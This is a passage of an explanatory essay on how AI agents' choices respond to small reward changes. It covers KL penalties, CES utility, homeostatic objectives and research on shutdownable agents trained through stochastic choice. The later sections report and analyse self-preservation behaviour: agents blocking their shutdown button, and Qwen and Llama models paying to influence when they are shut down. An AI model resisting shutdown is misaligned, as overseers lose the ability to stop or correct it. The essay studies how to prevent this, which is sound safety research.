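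*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) varied the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.3 in a model with half a billion parameters. Training used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a task called PantryPlan, with a coefficient of 0.3, the model's correct answers had a diversity score of 0.931, close to the base model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts was correct in 82.5% of cases. A strong KL penalty can therefore preserve the base model's mix of solutions, which would include X if the base model used it.

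In a second task, MathIR, the same coefficient gave a diversity score of only 0.099 and a success rate of 20.7%. A competing method, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, reached a success rate of 81.6% with a diversity score of 0.039. A KL penalty strong enough to soften the switch may therefore prevent a model from learning some tasks well.

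## Would a different form of preference make the response gradual?

A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual by having the agent choose partly at random. Designers could instead keep a strict maximiser and change its reward so that its best plan shifts gradually. The latency agent moves all 100 hours at once because H and X are perfect substitutes for it. Economists have a standard utility function that shows what happens as two goods become less perfect substitutes.

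### How easily one good replaces another

This is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For amounts q₁ and q₂ of two goods, it reads

U = (a·q₁ⁿ + b·q₂ⁿ)^(1/n),

where a and b are weights and n is at most 1. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − n), so σ no longer stands for a standard deviation here. At n = 1, the function is the plain sum a·q₁ + b·q₂, σ is infinite and the goods are perfect substitutes. As n falls, σ falls too and the indifference curves bow further inwards.

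A shopper spends her budget best when the last dollar she spends on each good adds the same utility. If the weights are equal and the prices are p₁ and p₂, this gives

q₁/q₂ = (p₂/p₁)^σ.

Suppose the second brand of salt costs 1% more than the first.

| Elasticity σ | Amount of the cheaper brand for each unit of the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 |
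| infinite | she buys only the cheaper brand |

The complete switch is therefore the limit of smooth responses as they get steeper. At σ = 1,000, the response is still mathematically smooth, but the shopper has practically stopped buying the more expensive brand.

For the latency agent, an hour of H and an hour of X use the same amount of time, so it can trade one for the other at an equal rate, and the rewards act as the weights. With a penalty of p, the agent divides its 100 hours so that x/h = ((10.02 − p)/10.00)^σ.

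| σ | Hours of X, no penalty | Hours of X, penalty of 0.03 | Hours of X, penalty of 0.03 and new error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.5 | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 1,000 | 88.1 | 26.9 | 73.1 |
| infinite | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At σ = 1,000, the last two figures match those for a softmax agent with a temperature of 0.01, although this agent never chooses at random. As with the softmax agent, a new error does less damage than it would with perfect substitutes, but the penalty also does less good. At σ = 100, the owner still loses about 2,375 with the penalty in place.

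To reduce X to one hour in 100, the designers would need a penalty of 0.07 at σ = 1,000, 0.47 at σ = 100 and 3.70 at σ = 10. No penalty below 10.02 reduces X to zero at any of these values, because with this utility function, an extra minute of X becomes worth more to the agent, without limit, as its time on X approaches zero.

### Diminishing returns and target levels

Some researchers want AI agents to have bowed indifference curves. Pihlakas (2025) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that adding up an agent's objectives would be adequate only if they were perfect substitutes. Eating more doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. In the extreme case of perfect complements, such as left and right shoes, more of one is almost worthless without more of the other.

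Pihlakas proposes two replacements for the plain sum. Objectives with no natural limit, such as collecting gold, get diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less to the score. Bodily needs get a target level, and the agent loses points for having too much as well as too little. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis.

An invented example shows how diminishing returns change the agent's plan. A robot divides 100 hours between two stations. An hour at the food station raises its food level by 0.10 and lowers its drink level by 0.09, and an hour at the drink station does the reverse. Both levels start at zero. If the reward is the sum of the two levels, every division of the hours earns 1.00. A bonus of 0.001 for each hour at the food station breaks the tie, and the robot spends all 100 hours there, which lowers its drink level to −9.

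Suppose the designers replace each level x by 1 − e^(−x) before adding. This function flattens for high levels and falls steeply for negative ones. An even split earns 0.79, while spending every hour on food earns about −8,100. The robot therefore splits its time evenly, and a small bonus can't make it abandon either station. This rule is a soft version of maximin, which maximizes the lowest level.

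But the bonus may not have the effect the designers want, because the robot needs slightly fewer hours at the food station when each hour supplies more food. If each hour adds 0.101 to the food level instead of 0.10, the robot spends 49.9 hours there instead of 50. In grid-world experiments, agents that added up food and drink settled on one of the two, while agents with concave scores kept returning to both. One agent with a strongly concave score also visited a gold tile less often once each visit was worth more.

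Pihlakas built a set of benchmarks on these ideas. An agent moves around a small grid and collects food, drink, gold or silver, depending on the test. The deep reinforcement learning agents trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, and Pihlakas then tested them on 100 episodes of 400 steps. The language model GPT-4o-mini learned only from the messages in its context. An agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules gave approximate lower and upper limits for the scores. The average scores below come from tests in which the grid's layout kept changing.

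| Task | Random moves | Best reinforcement learning agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target level | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with target levels | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The best trained agents were almost perfect at eating as much as possible, though some training algorithms did far worse. When food had a target level, even the best trained agent did about as badly as one that moved at random. The handwritten rules show that the tasks were feasible. With a fixed layout, the best score on the food target improved only to −72.91. An agent may therefore not learn to balance even when the reward makes balance the best plan.

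The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is thin. It had one training and one test episode per task, and it is a small model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Pihlakas also didn't vary the rewards by small amounts, so the benchmarks don't measure how gradually an agent responds to a penalty.

### When the choice can't be divided

Diminishing returns smooth the division of 100 hours, but not the original latency agent's single decision about one log.

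Flattening the total reward, for example by taking its logarithm, doesn't make the response gradual. Any increasing function keeps the options in the same order. The logarithm of 10.02 is still greater than the logarithm of 10.00, so the switch point stays at 0.02.

The result is different if the designers score speed and the log separately, and flatten each score before adding them. Suppose they use 1 − e^(−x) again. H has a speed score of 10.00 and X has 10.02, but flattening shrinks X's lead to 0.0000009. If the designers give X a log score of −0.03, which flattens to about −0.030, the agent takes H. No error in X's speed score can reverse this choice, because flattened speed can never exceed 1 and H's is 0.99995.

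This protects against one kind of error, but it has limits. An error of slightly more than 0.03 in the log score would still flip the choice. The protection also depends on how well the agent is doing. If the service were so slow that H scored −1.00 for speed and X scored −0.98, X's lead would be 0.054 after flattening, and the agent would switch off the log. None of this helps if the designers left the log out of the reward.

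Another reply to the objection is that the agent may make the same choice many times. If it looks after 100 services, each decision is indivisible, but the number of logs it switches off can change gradually. Suppose the designers write the reward so that X leads by 0.020 at the first service, and by 0.001 less for every log the agent has already switched off. The agent then switches off 20 logs without a penalty and 10 with a penalty of 0.01. To do this, it needs a running count of the logs it has switched off, much as Pihlakas's agents receive signals about their own food and drink levels.

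### When people want none of the harm

A gradual response isn't always better. An owner without a backup wants the agent to leave every log on. With perfect substitutes, a penalty of 0.03 is enough to ensure this, but an agent with a CES utility function prefers a mix and keeps doing some X.

But diminishing returns don't have to take the CES form. In the example with 100 services, X's lead starts at 0.020, so any penalty above that keeps all 100 logs on. With a penalty of 0.03, a new error of 0.02 in favour of X makes the agent switch off 10 logs, and the owner loses 500. An agent that treated H and X as perfect substitutes would switch off all 100, and the owner would lose 5,000. The designers can therefore have both a corner at zero harm and a gradual response to errors, as long as the agent places only a limited value on the first unit of harm.

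They can also put the curve into the penalty. The obvious way is to set a target of zero unlogged hours and subtract a multiple of the squared deviation, k·x², for x hours of X. The agent still takes 0.01/k hours of X, because the first minutes incur almost no penalty but earn the full lead of 0.02 per hour. Raising k reduces the harm, from 10 hours at k = 0.001 to one hour at k = 0.01, but never eliminates it.

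Adding a fixed penalty for each hour of X solves this. With a total penalty of 0.03·x + 0.001·x², even the first minute of X lowers the agent's total reward, so the agent takes none. If a new error then adds 0.02 to the reward for each hour of X, the agent takes five hours and the owner loses 250. The fixed hourly penalty makes avoiding X the best plan, and the quadratic term limits the damage when the fixed penalty is too small.

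Pihlakas suggests something similar for safety objectives in general. The agent may trade them off a little, but their weight should grow exponentially as the agent moves further from the target. For a harm that people want to rule out, the weight also has to start high enough to outweigh the gain from the first small violation.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

All these agents can still rank any two options by a single number. Some philosophers have proposed agents that can't.

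Suppose someone has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If she is indifferent in the economist's sense, a one-dollar discount on the mountain trip will make her choose it. But she may well remain undecided between the mountains and the sea, even though she prefers the discounted mountain trip to the same trip at full price. In that case she has a preferential gap between the two destinations, and philosophers call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

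No utility function can represent a person who has no preference between a trip to the mountains and a trip to the sea, and still has none after the mountain trip is discounted. If the two trips had equal utility, and the discount raised the utility of the mountain trip, the person would have to prefer the discounted trip to the sea.

Preferential gaps are attractive when designers want an agent not to care about something. Under Armstrong's utility indifference, a small error in the compensation gives the agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button, whereas an agent with a preferential gap would still have no preference about whether the button is pressed.

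Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents towards this pattern in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A run lasts from when the agent starts until somebody shuts it down. The researchers want an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length, so that it does useful work, but none between runs of different lengths.

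### Rewarding an agent for varying its choice

The training method lowers the agent's reward when it repeats a run length. The agent plays a series of runs in identical simulated worlds, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. For a coin of value c, it receives

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, i is the index of the current run, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding.

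With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the factor in front of c/m is 1 for both lengths in the first run. In the second run, it is 0.95 if the agent repeats its earlier choice and 1.05 if it changes. Over two perfect runs, an agent that always picks the same length earns 1.95, and one that alternates earns 2.05. But the designers stop the agent from remembering its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability 0.5, which earns 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward always spreads its choices evenly over the available lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

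The method was tested on a small grid where a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Ten agents trained with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one. Entropy measured how evenly an agent chose between the two lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same one to 1 for an even split. It was 0.99 with the new reward and 0.20 with the ordinary one, which corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time. Agents with the new reward collected 90% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the others.

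In a test closer to a near-tie, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100, while the coin for the other run length stayed at 1. The entropy stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so the agents kept choosing both lengths, each at least 11% of the time, even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. This is possible because each repetition of a run length lowers its reward by a tenth. A tenfold advantage for the long run therefore disappears after 22 more long runs than short ones.

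The agents in these tests trained on the same grid they were tested on. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Entropy on the new grids averaged 0.75 for agents trained with the PPO algorithm and 0.77 for those trained with A2C. These agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the available coins, respectively, than agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice may have kept the networks from learning the training grids too closely (overfitting).

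Cullen and colleagues also trained a language model on written descriptions of such grids, with five possible plans to choose from. On new descriptions, it reached an entropy of 0.96 and always picked the best plan for its chosen length. But picking one of five listed plans is much easier than carrying out a long task, and they call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

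### Would the agent resist shutdown half the time?

If lacking a preference means choosing at random, an agent with no preference about run length might choose to resist shutdown, so the lack of preference would be a poor safeguard.

Thornley and colleagues reply that the actions of an agent in the real world only make some run lengths more likely than others. They expect that a capable agent that lacks a preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. Similarly, someone who is happy to toss a coin between two restaurants won't pay to have the coin weighted.

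In an invented example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or spend some of its time blocking it.

| | Shutdown after one day | Shutdown after two days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 80% chance, 10 tasks done | 20% chance, 20 tasks done |
| Block the button | 10% chance, 9 tasks done | 90% chance, 19 tasks done |

An agent that maximises the expected number of tasks blocks the button, because this raises that number from 12 to 18. A neutral agent compares the plans separately for each run length. It completes one fewer task if it blocks the button, whether it runs for one day or two, so it always leaves the button alone. It would do the same if a second day were worth 2,000 tasks.

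The argument assumes that resisting shutdown always leaves the agent worse off. If blocking the button saved a little work, so that the agent finished 10.01 tasks in one day or 20.01 in two, the same comparison would make it block the button every time. A reward error that overvalued blocking by 1.01 tasks would have the same effect. The agent ignores differences between run lengths, but within each length it still picks the option that scores higher, so its choice still has a switch point.

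Cullen and colleagues describe a stronger condition for when one plan is better for some lengths and worse for others. The agent adds up each plan's expected utility for every length, without weighting by how likely each length is, and takes the plan with the higher total. In the example, leaving the button alone scores 30 and blocking it scores 28. If blocking gave 9 tasks in one day but 22 in two, it would score 31, and the agent would block the button.

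Thornley and colleagues call the argument that random choice in training leads to safe behaviour in the world "somewhat speculative". An online summary of the later research, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a partial test. Two language models, Qwen and Llama, could pay to influence when shutdown occurred, which they had not done in training. Training with the new reward roughly halved the average probability that they would pay. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. In theory, both probabilities should have fallen to zero.

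The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell much further. Training reduced it from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. A developer who always used the model's most likely answer would therefore see almost no interference, but one who sampled from its probabilities would still see it in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

### The cost of ignoring differences

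An agent with a gap also ignores differences that people care about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) considers a grid where a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. The agent can collect more coins in the longer run, but a neutral agent chooses it only half the time, no matter how many extra coins it offers. Thorstad concludes that the loss in performance has no limit. With two lengths, though, the agent still collects on average at least half of what a maximiser would, because it takes the longer run half the time.

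Thornley and colleagues deliberately accept this loss. They measure an agent's usefulness only against the best run of the length it chose, because a measure that counted all coins would favour agents that prefer to run for longer, and such agents might resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that longer runs are often better for people too. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and Thorstad argues that existing theorems and experiments leave this largely open.

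A preferential gap between H and X would also stop the small penalty from changing the latency agent's choices. Suppose the agent has no preference between H and X when their rewards differ by 1.00 or less, and in that case chooses each half the time.

| Penalty on X | New error in favour of X | Lead of X | Choice | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | random | 25 |
| 0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | random | 25 |
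| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | random | 25 |
| 1.03 | 0 | −1.01 | H | 0 |
| 1.03 | 0.02 | −0.99 | random | 25 |

When the penalty is 0.03, neither the penalty nor the error of 0.02 affects the agent's choice any longer. To make the agent choose H reliably, the designers need a penalty of more than 1.02. At 1.03, the agent is close to the edge of the gap, and the same error sends it back to choosing at random. The owner's loss now jumps twice, once at each edge of the gap, and each jump is half as large as before.

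A tiny change in reward doesn't flip Thornley's agents from one run length to another, because their lack of preference between run lengths is meant to hold whatever the difference in reward. This suits a choice that designers want the agent to leave to others, such as when to shut it down, but not the choice between H and X, where the designers want the agent to choose H every time.

The designers could add a rule that the agent takes H whenever it has no preference. The agent would then switch off the log only if X led by more than 1.00. But a maximiser with a penalty of 1.00 on X makes the same choices, except in exact ties. In either case, the designers have to know which option is harmful.
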